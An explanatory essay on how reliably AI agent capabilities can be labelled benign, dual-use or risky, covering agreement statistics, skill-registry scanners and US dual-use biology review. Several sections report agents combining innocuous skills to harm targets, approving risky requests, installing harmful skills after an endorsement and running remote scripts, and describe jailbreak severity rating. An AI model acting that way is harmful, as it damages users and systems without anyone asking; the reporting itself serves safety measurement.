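# How reliably AI agent capabilities can be labelled benign, dual-use or risky

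## What the labels are and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, browsing the web, sending messages and moving files. To assess how dangerous agents are, researchers, companies and security teams often sort what the agents do or talk about into tiers, a small set of ordered risk labels. A typical set is benign, dual-use (able to serve both legitimate and harmful purposes) and risky. People do some of this sorting by hand, and language models and automated scanners do much of the rest. Counts of the labels then support claims about which dangerous behaviours are common and which are spreading. Those claims depend on whether a second labeller, given the same material, would assign the same labels.

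In *Behind the Prompt* (March 2026), Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues searched posts on Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, for mentions of 47 capabilities. They labelled 29 benign (GitHub and Python, for example), 11 dual-use (trading, automation) and 7 risky (injection, exploits), and found that mentions of the dual-use capabilities spread fastest. Another team might have sorted the 47 differently. Automation could easily be labelled benign, and a stricter team might call Python dual-use because it can also be used to run attacks. If a handful of capabilities changed tier, the dual-use group might no longer be the fastest to spread. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention a manual review of their keyword patterns but give no figure for how well any two people agreed on the tiers.

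### What carries the label

Studies often apply the labels benign, dual-use and risky to different things. One example is a port scanner, a program that checks which network entrances a computer has open. Administrators use port scanners to find holes in their own systems, and intruders use them on other people's. A researcher could label a port scanner at any of five points.

| What gets the label | Example | What the label leaves open |
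|---|---|---|
| A reference | An agent's post recommends the scanner | Whether the agent has the scanner or could run it |
| A capability | The agent has a working copy of the scanner | Whether the agent will use it, and on what |
| An action | The agent scans one address | Who owns the address, and what came before and after |
| A trajectory (the full record of an agent's steps on one task) | The agent scans, finds an old login page and tries passwords | Whether the owner had agreed to a test |
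| A request | A user asks for the open ports on a server | What the agent would actually do in response |

The widest gap is between mentioning a capability and having it. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that they tracked mentions, and that post data cannot show whether an agent can execute a capability it mentions. Their "risky" tier therefore captures risky topics, so a security newsletter would also score high on this measure.

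Capabilities bring a different difficulty because much of their risk lies outside what reviewers inspect. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are installable bundles of instructions for an agent, sometimes with code. They distinguish the bundle from the outside tools and services it can reach, and both from what the agent does at runtime. They point out that a skill with harmless files can still give an agent too much authority, while a high-risk skill may be legitimate if its author documents it properly and people deploy it in a suitable setting. On their account, trust depends on whether a skill's declared purpose, its requested authority and the agent's working environment fit together, so two reviewers who read identical code could reach different verdicts because they imagined different deployments.

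The label for a trajectory can also differ from the labels for its actions. Reading a file, compressing it and uploading it are each ordinary steps, but together they amount to theft if the file is a customer database and the destination is a stranger's server. An annotator who sees the steps one at a time may label all three benign, and one who sees the whole trajectory may label it risky, without either being wrong. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the kind of item the annotators labelled, and high agreement on single actions is no evidence that people would agree about trajectories or about words in posts.

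### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable when different labellers using the same codebook (the written definitions and rules) give the same answer. They are valid when they measure what they are meant to measure, which here is real risk.

Labels can easily be consistent without being correct. Suppose two annotators follow a codebook rule to mark a post as risky whenever it contains the word "exploit". They will agree on every post unless one of them makes a slip. But they will wrongly mark a notice that a company has fixed an exploit, and they will miss a post that explains how to steal passwords without using the word. An automated keyword search returns identical labels every time it is run on the same posts, even if the keywords are poorly chosen.

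Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. But agreement does not guarantee validity, they add, since two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, notes that oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement without validity. He also warns against attributing every low score to careless annotation, because some items are ambiguous. That warning seems especially relevant to the dual-use tier, which by definition covers capabilities that can be put to either benign or harmful use.

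How a team collects its labels matters as much as the score it then computes. Artstein and Poesio report the conditions that Klaus Krippendorff, a scholar of content analysis, set for data meant to test reproducibility. Researchers should fix the written instructions in advance, choose at least three coders by criteria that others could apply, and have the coders work without consulting one another. Long-standing collaborators are a poor choice because they may agree through knowing what the study is for, and labels decided by a vote after discussion cannot test reproducibility at all. *Behind the Prompt* uses the phrase "validated by manual review", which could describe a procedure that meets these conditions or one colleague reading through a finished list.

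### From percent agreement to kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two labellers chose the same label. Its weakness is that some matches happen by chance, at a rate that varies between studies. Two people who label at random, using each label equally often, will match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is higher when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories and two labellers assign labels at random in that proportion, they will match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be below chance.

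The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on agreement statistics, gives an example in which three observers judge the same 100 cases. Observers A and B each say yes to 20 cases, with 10 in common. Observer C says no to every case. B and C each agree with A on 80 cases, although C has exercised no judgement. In a safety study, C would be an annotator who labels every action benign.

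Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For each label, pₑ includes the proportion of items to which the first rater gave that label times the proportion to which the second rater gave it, and these products are added together. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters match as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they match less often than that. For A and B above, pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, which gives a kappa of 0.375, while kappa for A and C is exactly 0.

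Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch as equally bad. With ordered tiers that seems wrong, since a benign/risky split is a worse failure than a benign/dual-use split. Weighted kappa gives each kind of mismatch a weight w and compares the total weight observed with the total expected by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × expected share)

Linear weights grow with the number of steps between two labels, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that number. The choice can greatly change the measured agreement. In an example on the University of York page, a health visitor and a family doctor rated 366 patients on a four-point scale from poor to excellent, and their agreement was 0.13 unweighted, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Researchers should therefore fix the weights before they see the data, and state them. Linear weights also assume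 that dual-use is exactly halfway between benign and risky, but a label about possible purposes may not belong at the midpoint of a scale of danger.

With three or more raters, many studies use Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on each item as the share of rater pairs that match. If n raters out of N chose a given label, that label contributes n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), and the sum over labels is the item's agreement. When two annotators call an action dual-use and a third calls it risky, one pair in three matches, so the item scores 0.33. The average over items replaces pₒ. To get pₑ, the method pools everyone's labels and adds up the squared share of each. The rest of the formula is unchanged. As Artstein and Poesio note, this pooling makes Fleiss' kappa closer to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, than to Cohen's kappa, despite its name. The numerical difference is usually small.

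Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and accepts a distance function that sets how far apart two labels are. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with 12 items and four observers, in which 7 of the 48 values are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. A reported "alpha = 0.8" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance function was used.

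### Scoring one labeller against another

All of these coefficients measure agreement without treating any rater's labels as correct. When researchers test a scanner or an LLM judge (a language model that assigns labels in place of a human annotator), they usually treat one set of labels as the reference standard and count departures from it as errors. Sensitivity is the share of risky items that the labeller flags, and specificity is the share of safe items that it leaves unflagged. Reporting both is more informative than a single agreement figure because missed attacks and false alarms have different consequences.

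In practice, "truly" in those definitions means "according to the reference standard", and a machine may have produced that standard. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts in their dataset a silver standard because the skill registry generated them automatically, without human annotators. A sensitivity of 90% against such labels means that a scanner flagged 90% of the items that another automated system had flagged.

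### Where the verbal bands come from

Papers often translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "substantial". The words go back to Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who proposed this scale:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

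Landis and Koch divided kappa values into labelled ranges because they needed a consistent vocabulary for one example. In it, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The two doctors agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. They did not base the cut-offs on how different levels of agreement affect a study's conclusions.

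Artstein and Poesio describe how computational linguists adopted a stricter rule from content analysis, under which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, the source of that rule, later called even 0.8 a pretty low standard. A kappa of 0.65, which one tradition calls "substantial", is therefore too low under this rule for even a tentative conclusion.

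Kappa is also imprecise when the sample is small. If a second team sorted the 47 capabilities into tiers of the same sizes (29, 11 and 7) and matched the original labels on 40 of them, kappa would be 0.73, since about 46% would match by chance alone. With the usual approximate formula for the standard error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.91, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement.

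### When the risky label is rare

Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of items that carry a given label. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 agent actions as risky or safe and agree on 940 of them. Here are two ways that could happen.

| | Both flag | Only one flags | Both clear | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions rare | 20 | 60 (30 each way) | 920 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |
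| Risky actions common | 470 | 60 (30 each way) | 470 | 94% | 50% | 0.88 |

The raters agree on 94% of actions in both rows. In the upper row, each rater flags 50 actions, or 5%, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37. In the lower row, each rater flags half the actions, so chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a medical parallel. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly always on "yes", and kappa was 0.18. The paper then rebalances the table by hand to 27 joint "yes" and 26 joint "no" ratings, which raises kappa to 0.77 without changing the level of agreement.

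Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) argues that skewed labels, which are common in safety evaluation, can lower chance-corrected scores even when judges often agree, and therefore reports raw agreement as well. James points to Gwet's AC1, which models chance agreement differently and is more stable on skewed data. For the two rows above, AC1 is about 0.93 and 0.88, so the rare case now scores slightly higher than the balanced one.

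Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. When one label is very common, indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement, so the test is whether the raters can agree on the rare label. They show that in such cases kappa is close to the share of one rater's flagged items that the other rater also flagged. In the upper row of the table that share is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In the lower row it is 470 out of 500. This argument is strong for risk labels, because the rare tier is usually the one the study is about. The raters in the upper row agree on 94% of all items, but their lists of dangerous actions would have less than half their entries in common.

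Despite this defence, kappas from different datasets still aren't comparable, because kappa depends on how common risky items are as well as on the labellers' skill. The University of York page models two observers who are each right with the same probability, whatever the true answer. If that probability is 95%, kappa is 0.81 when half the items are risky, 0.45 when one in 20 is, and 0.14 when one in 100 is. So labellers will get a higher kappa on a test set with a high proportion of risky examples, as many benchmarks have, than they would on ordinary traffic.

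Rarity also distorts simple counts. If a scanner with the same 95% sensitivity and specificity checks 10,000 skills, of which 100 are risky, it correctly flags 95 risky skills and wrongly flags 495 safe ones. The raw count would suggest that 5.9% of skills are risky when the true figure is 1%, and about five in six flags would be false.

### Merging tiers

Researchers often merge the three tiers into two, because dual-use is hard to define or because a yes/no answer is easier to act on. Suppose two raters have sorted 100 capabilities as follows.

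| | Rater 2: benign | Rater 2: dual-use | Rater 2: risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: benign | 54 | 4 | 0 | 58 |
| Rater 1: dual-use | 4 | 15 | 9 | 28 |
| Rater 1: risky | 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 58 | 28 | 14 | 100 |

The labellers agree on 74 capabilities, and kappa is 0.54. Kappa rises to 0.64 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights, because the labellers never put the same capability at opposite ends of the scale. Two of the tiers can also be merged without changing any judgement.

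| Scale | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign / dual-use / risky | 74% | 43% | 0.54 |
| Benign / everything else | 92% | 51% | 0.84 |
| Benign or dual-use / risky | 82% | 76% | 0.25 |

These raters can tell benign capabilities from the rest but often disagree about whether a capability is dual-use or risky. Merging dual-use with risky removes 18 of the 26 disagreements. Merging benign with dual-use removes only 8, and it puts 86 of each rater's 100 capabilities under one label, which sharply raises chance agreement. Percent agreement rises after either merger, even though after the second the raters agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

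Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in any table with three or more categories, apart from trivial cases, some merger raises kappa and another lowers it. The direction depends on how often the raters confuse the two merged categories compared with how often they would by chance. In the table above, they confuse dual-use and risky 18 times, against about 8 expected by chance, and benign and dual-use 8 times, against about 32. Merging neighbouring categories on an ordered scale tends to raise kappa, according to the University of York page, where kappa for four-point health ratings climbs from 0.13 to 0.31 in two mergers. Merging benign and dual-use is an exception, because it lowers kappa.

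In the first of those tables, both raters put 14 capabilities in the risky tier, but only five capabilities are on both lists. If a paper published only the tier sizes, the raters would appear to agree perfectly on this tier. The totals might be enough to support a claim about how common risky capabilities are, but the result for how fast they spread depends on which capabilities are on the list.

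Warrens cautions against merging a scale's categories on statistical grounds alone, because the merged scale may be more reliable but lack face validity, meaning that it no longer looks like a measure of what it is supposed to measure. Combining the dual-use and risky labels for the 47 Moltbook capabilities might well have produced a higher kappa, but it would have made it impossible to tell whether dual-use capabilities spread faster than risky ones.

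## Why a capability may have no fixed risk label

Two people may label a capability differently because one of them made a mistake, or because there was no single right label. A better codebook prevents mistakes, but it helps much less if the risk depends on who is using the capability, what else they have installed and what other tools exist that year, because a labeller who sees only the capability has to guess the rest. There are arguments that intent, combination and timing each make the risk partly invisible to a labeller, though some of these arguments apply more widely than others.

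### Hidden intent

People configure the agents on Moltbook with private instructions, and outsiders see only what the agents post. Zerhoudi and colleagues formalise this problem in their Conjecture 1. It holds that if the operator set the instructions before the observation period began, an observer cannot use a post's text, timing, community, votes and replies to determine whether the agent produced it on its own or a human directed it.

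For any post that an agent wrote on its own, an operator could have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, and the post would have looked the same. An observer therefore can't tell which happened from anything they can see. Real instructions range from vague guidance to exact dictation, but if the two extremes look alike, the cases between them will too.

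Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception. A post is more likely to be autonomous if the agent responds to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. A slow response is no evidence either way. Even the inference from a fast response seems weak, since an operator can instruct an agent in advance to comment on any breaking news.

The construction shows that both histories are possible, which leaves open how probable each one is. By Bayes' rule,

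odds that a human directed the post = prior odds × P(post | directed) / P(post | autonomous)

and the construction guarantees only that the top of the fraction is above zero. Suppose humans direct half of all posts, and advertisements for a cryptocurrency are four times as common among directed posts as among autonomous ones. An annotator who labels every such advertisement "directed" will be right 80% of the time. The trouble is that nobody could confirm the 80% from the posts, because they contain no reference standard to score the annotator against.

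Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, makes more progress by classifying agents instead of posts. Moltbook agents normally wake on a schedule, so Li measured how regularly each one posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li interprets the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. This is compatible with the conjecture, which concerns single posts. Li had no agents known to be autonomous or human-influenced on which to test the method, and an operator could defeat it by sending prompts at regular intervals.

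Even perfect attribution would not yield a risk label, because knowing that a human directed a post does not reveal what the human wanted. Li concedes that the method cannot distinguish malicious manipulation from testing, legitimate collaboration or artistic performance. Similarly, an administrator and an intruder can each have an agent run the same port scan. Two annotators who see only the scan may disagree about its purpose because they have different expectations about who runs scans.

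People seem to agree on a label when the text states the purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one underlying task. Within a set, the capability stays fixed and only the intent changes. Four human annotators accepted the dual-use label on 97.8% of the dual-use prompts, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. This was easier than labelling from scratch, because the annotators were confirming labels that the prompts had been written to fit, and a language model had already filtered out sets in which the intent didn't match the label. The model that wrote the prompts often made the dual-use version too malicious or too benign, which suggests that the dual-use category is narrow and hard to write for even deliberately.

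Small changes of wording can also be taken as signs of intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI compare two prompts that ask for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. They class one as dual-use and the other as malicious, because the second opens by asking how to light the charge. The company's o3 model answered the dual-use prompt in full and refused the malicious one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent can be "relatively subjective", and that their automated classifier marks some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

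These problems affect only labels that depend on intent. Two annotators can settle whether a file contains working exploit code by running it in a sandbox, whatever its author intended. The keyword tiers in *Behind the Prompt* also do not depend on intent, because they record only what a post mentions.

### Harm from combination

Ordinary skills, like ordinary actions, can combine to enable theft. An agent can steal data using one skill that only reads files and another that only sends data over the network. Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents may together be able to reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone, when the goal requires combining their capabilities. The proof does not show how often this happens.

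In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to count pairs of skills that may be risky only when combined. They studied ClawHub, the public skill registry of the agent framework OpenClaw. Their scanner checks each skill's text and code for eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data out, accessing credentials and starting processes. They define ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out, which together could allow data theft. A skill is "individually safe" if its own capabilities include none of these combinations, and a pair is a candidate risk if both skills are individually safe but together complete one.

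Of 1,520 skills, 651 were individually safe. They form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs completed a forbidden pattern. Wang and colleagues audited 200 matches between a pair and a pattern, and estimate that 18.2% of all such matches are real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). They estimate that about 4% of all pairs are real risks, assuming that a pair's matches are either all real or all spurious. One person gave the final verdicts in the audit after seeing those of two language models, and upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but even 4% would be more than 8,000 pairs.

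Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested what agents do with such combinations. They define skill composition risk as the risk that skills which look safe in isolation produce unsafe changes when an agent uses them in a shared context. The risk of one path through a set of skills is

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability of harm if it does. In 150 test cases, Xie and colleagues paired a skill that finds targets with a skill that acts on them, and counted a trial as harmful only if the agent acted on the target it had found. The average rate of harm across nine models was 0% with the finding skill alone, 1.4% with the acting skill alone and 33.6% with both, even though the prompt for both used ordinary task language.

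The near-zero rates are partly a result of the scoring, which counted a trial as harmful only if it included both a discovery and an action. The 33.6% rate is more informative, but results varied widely between models. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Labelling pairs of skills instead of single skills would therefore still not produce a fixed label, because the same pairs were harmless with one model and almost always harmful with another.

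The other two tests are weaker evidence that two good skills can combine badly. In one, the rate of harmful installations rose from 1.1% to 83.9% when a security-themed skill endorsed the installation. But the skill being installed was already harmful, so this shows only that an endorsement can get a bad skill accepted. In the other, agents approved 15.7% of risky requests when the surrounding context was unrelated to the decision and 27.0% when it was related. That rise occurred without a second skill. Adding a skill that gave stronger advice, still without formal authorization, raised the rate to 34.0%.

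In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a remote script, and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and 11 of 18 with a pair that completed the forbidden pattern. When the user asks for the harmful act outright, the request and the model matter more than the pair of skills. The combination seems to matter most in cases like those of Xie and colleagues, where nobody asks for harm and the agent causes it by combining ordinary steps.

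Marking a skill as risky whenever it could supply any part of a forbidden pattern would flag far too many skills. Each of the eight capabilities that Wang and colleagues track appears in at least one of their ten patterns, and 70.5% of the skills can send data over the network. The same problem would arise with the Moltbook tiers. GitHub and Python are both in the benign tier, but an agent that fetches a script from GitHub and runs it with Python has performed the same steps as a malware installer.

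The label "safe on its own" is still valid if readers take it literally. But two capabilities with that label are not necessarily safe together, and adding up the labels of an agent's capabilities does not measure the agent's risk.

### A moving baseline

A capability's label can also change while the capability stays the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The scale runs from 0 to 4, and one factor is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools gets a 0, whatever its other features.

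Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a real flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have been rated severe. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the gain and the rating would both be zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Anthropic says the rating changes because "the baseline moved".

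This hypothetical case shows what follows from a definition, not what happened in an experiment. Someone could reject the definition and rate the harm an attacker could do with the output, regardless of what other tools offer. That rating would change too, but because people have patched many of the vulnerable servers. On an unpatched server, the flaw is as dangerous as it was in 2021. Two raters who know the full history of Log4Shell could therefore still disagree today if one rates the damage and the other rates what the model adds.

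Anthropic treats the discovery of a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. When risk is measured by gain in this way, each capable model that any company releases lowers the rating of the next one. This measure is reasonable for deciding whether to block a request, since blocking achieves little if the attacker can use another model. But it is a poor way to track danger over time, because the number of capabilities rated high-risk could fall while attackers as a group became more capable.

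This matters more in longer studies. The Moltbook data cover only 12 days, so the baseline can't have moved far. A comparison between 2026 and 2028 would need either one set of labels fixed at a stated date or new labels for each year, and the two methods could easily show opposite trends.

### Three meanings of the middle tier

Raters also need to agree on what the middle tier is for. It has several names, including dual-use, suspicious and review, and current schemes use it in three different senses.

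In its most familiar sense, "dual-use" describes the capability itself, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Zerhoudi and colleagues put trading and automation in this tier and attribute the tier's fast spread to the broad applicability of the capabilities in it. Even this sense leaves room for different categories. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, use "offensive/dual-use" for security-research and attack-simulation tools, which are offensive by design but do not attack the agent or its user. A trading bot would not fit their category, and some of their attack tools would probably belong in the risky tier of *Behind the Prompt*, alongside exploits.

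The dual-use label can also describe a rater's uncertainty about the user's intent. *OpenSafeIntent* uses it for prompts whose intent is ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues define dual-use queries as having both legitimate and harmful applications, but also present them as cases where the user's intent is unclear.

Registries often use the middle tier to tell users what to do. OpenClaw explains that a "Review" status on ClawHub means users should read the findings before installing, and that the release may still be legitimate. The registry also gives verdicts of clean, suspicious or malicious, and OpenClaw's *API and trust* page describes a "suspicious" release as one that needs caution or review.

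Here is how three raters, each using one of these senses, might label a password-cracking tool. All three have the same facts.

| Situation | Has both kinds of use | Intent is unclear | Needs review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows why the user wants it, and nobody has reviewed it | Dual-use | Dual-use | Dual-use |
| The system's owner has authorised the test, but nobody has reviewed the tool | Dual-use | Benign | Dual-use |
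| The owner has authorised the test, and a reviewer has approved the tool | Dual-use | Benign | Benign |

The raters here agree when they have the least information and start to disagree as they learn more, because authorization resolves doubts about intent but doesn't change what the tool could be used for. Discussing the evidence won't help, since they don't dispute any of it. In a pilot study of only ambiguous cases, the raters would agree perfectly, which would hide the problem.

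Some newer schemes separate uncertain cases from potentially harmful ones. Of the 182,699 skill records in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), 139 are labelled "harmful or dual-use" and 29,840 "uncertain". Merging the two labels would create a middle tier made up almost entirely of unresolved cases. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rate intent and harm separately. They call a skill suspicious if its intent is uncertain, and risky if its intent is legitimate but its behaviour could do damage.

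Yang and colleagues applied this scheme to 350 skills that two earlier datasets had labelled malicious. They confirmed the label for 95 of 157 skills in one dataset and 148 of 193 in the other, so 107 labels (about 31%) changed. Roughly half of the 107 became benign, and the rest went into the two middle categories. Some of the relabelled skills exposed users to risk but showed no sign of malice, and others looked odd but lacked enough evidence of an attack. The new labels are no more certain to be right than the originals, but the size of the change shows how much the labels depend on the criteria.

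The choice of label also affects a detector's measured precision. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 skills that their detector had flagged. They found 131 malicious, 80 offensive or dual-use and 27 harmless, and the reviewers could not agree on the other 121. Among the skills the reviewers agreed on, precision is 83% if the 80 are excluded and 89% if they count as correct flags. Etteib and colleagues report both figures. A user who wants warnings only about malicious skills would count the 80 as false alarms, which lowers precision to 55% (131 of 238).

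The share of skills counted as risky can vary widely with the definition of risk. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored 6,309 skills separately for malicious intent, the severity of the exposure they create and the capabilities they contain. About 5% had a verdict of suspected or likely malice, about 25% had serious exposure, and about 70% had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands.

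### Ranking capabilities by who gains

The best reply to these arguments is that risk labels can depend on context and still be useful if they put capabilities in roughly the right order. Anthropic offers a way to order them. It accepts that all security capabilities are dual-use, but divides cyber uses into four categories and justifies the prohibited end on the grounds that those capabilities offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.

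Capabilities can be ranked by the gap between what they add for attackers and what they add for defenders, across everyone likely to use them. This criterion avoids much of the difficulty about intent, because raters need a view of the whole population of users but don't need to know what any one of them wants. It also gives raters a shared question to answer, unlike "is this dual-use?"

Rating a capability by how much it helps attackers compared with defenders works well at the extremes. Ransomware helps extortionists a great deal and the people defending a hospital network very little, while the reverse is true of installing security patches. Two raters could disagree about the size of either gap and still rate ransomware as riskier than patching, so the arguments above would have little effect on a study that compared only such clear cases.

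For capabilities in the middle of the ranking, the gap is small or unknown. Breaking into a system, gaining higher privileges on it and writing an exploit are routine in both authorised security tests and crimes. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, so judging these capabilities requires the context that the ranking was meant to leave out. Some similar capabilities also get very different labels. Anthropic counts debugging malware as prohibited and reverse-engineering it as benign, although an analyst taking malware apart may do much the same things as the malware's author trying to fix it.

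A capability's risk ranking depends on the size of the potential harm as well as on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including evading security software and moving data out of a network. It prohibits them anyway because the potential harm is high and real attackers use them often. Two raters who weigh these factors differently will produce different rankings.

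A ranking of single capabilities can also miss risks that arise when capabilities are combined. Reading files and sending data each help ordinary users far more than thieves, but an agent that can do both could be used to steal files. The ranking also needs a date, because both A and D change as other tools appear.

The criterion is hardest to apply outside security because it requires an attacker and a defender, and most of what agents do involves neither. For instance, it is unclear who the defender against automation would be. Raters could use a broader comparison, such as harm to the public against benefit to the user, but they could disagree about whose losses count.

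## Expert review of dual-use research in the life sciences

Since the early 2000s, biologists and US officials have tried to make dual use a label that reviewers can apply to research before anyone funds or publishes it. Nearly any finding about how a disease spreads could in principle help someone spread it, so a label for everything with a possible harmful use would cover most of biology. Officials therefore defined a narrower category using lists of organisms and of worrying results, and left the remaining decisions to expert panels.

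### From experiments of concern to a list of agents

In 2001 Australian scientists working on a contraceptive for mice published an experiment that had made mousepox, a mouse virus, much more lethal. Security analysts feared that others could use the same approach on smallpox. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, treats the episode as a prime example of the research that set off the debate. In late 2003 a US National Academies report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, recommended that reviewers examine seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before the work began. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective; make a pathogen drug-resistant, more virulent, more transmissible or harder to detect; change which hosts it infects; or turn an organism or toxin into a weapon.

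All seven items on the list are effects, so a reviewer can apply it without knowing what the researcher intends. But the reviewer has to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The mousepox team hadn't set out to make a deadlier virus, and a reviewer could easily have approved their proposal.

In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, proposed a definition to separate dual use research of concern (DURC) from dual-use research in general, which includes nearly all life-science research. Research is DURC if, on current understanding, one can reasonably anticipate that it will yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment, among other things. This test rules out far-fetched fears, but it depends on what a reasonable reviewer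 knows, and current understanding changes from year to year. The official 2014 version added that the threat had to be "significant" and its potential consequences "broad". The 2024 version drops "broad" and replaces "directly" with a phrase that allows minor modification. Each change moves the threshold, which no version defines numerically.

The 2014 policy for research institutions added lists to check before applying this definition. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) explains that institutions had to check whether an experiment involved any of 15 listed agents and any of seven listed kinds of experiment. A panel of at least five people, called an institutional review entity, then judged the risk. These steps require different amounts of judgement. Anyone can look up whether an organism is on a list of 15, but deciding whether an experiment is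 likely to make it more transmissible takes expertise. Deciding whether the result would pose a significant threat takes both expertise and a view about who might misuse it.

In 2024 the government merged this policy with its separate rules for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Category 1 of the merged policy covered DURC, and Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. In January 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, instructed researchers to check their work against both categories when proposing a project and throughout it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the *New York Times*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who worries more about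 impeding useful research, also welcomed it but said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known test of expert judgement came before most of these rules existed. In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could come to spread through the air between ferrets. NSABB recommended that the journals publish them without certain details. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 heard further non-public information and concluded that the full papers should appear once the organisers had dealt with public messaging. In late March NSABB reversed its verdict and backed publication of revised versions of both papers, one of them by only 12 votes to 6.

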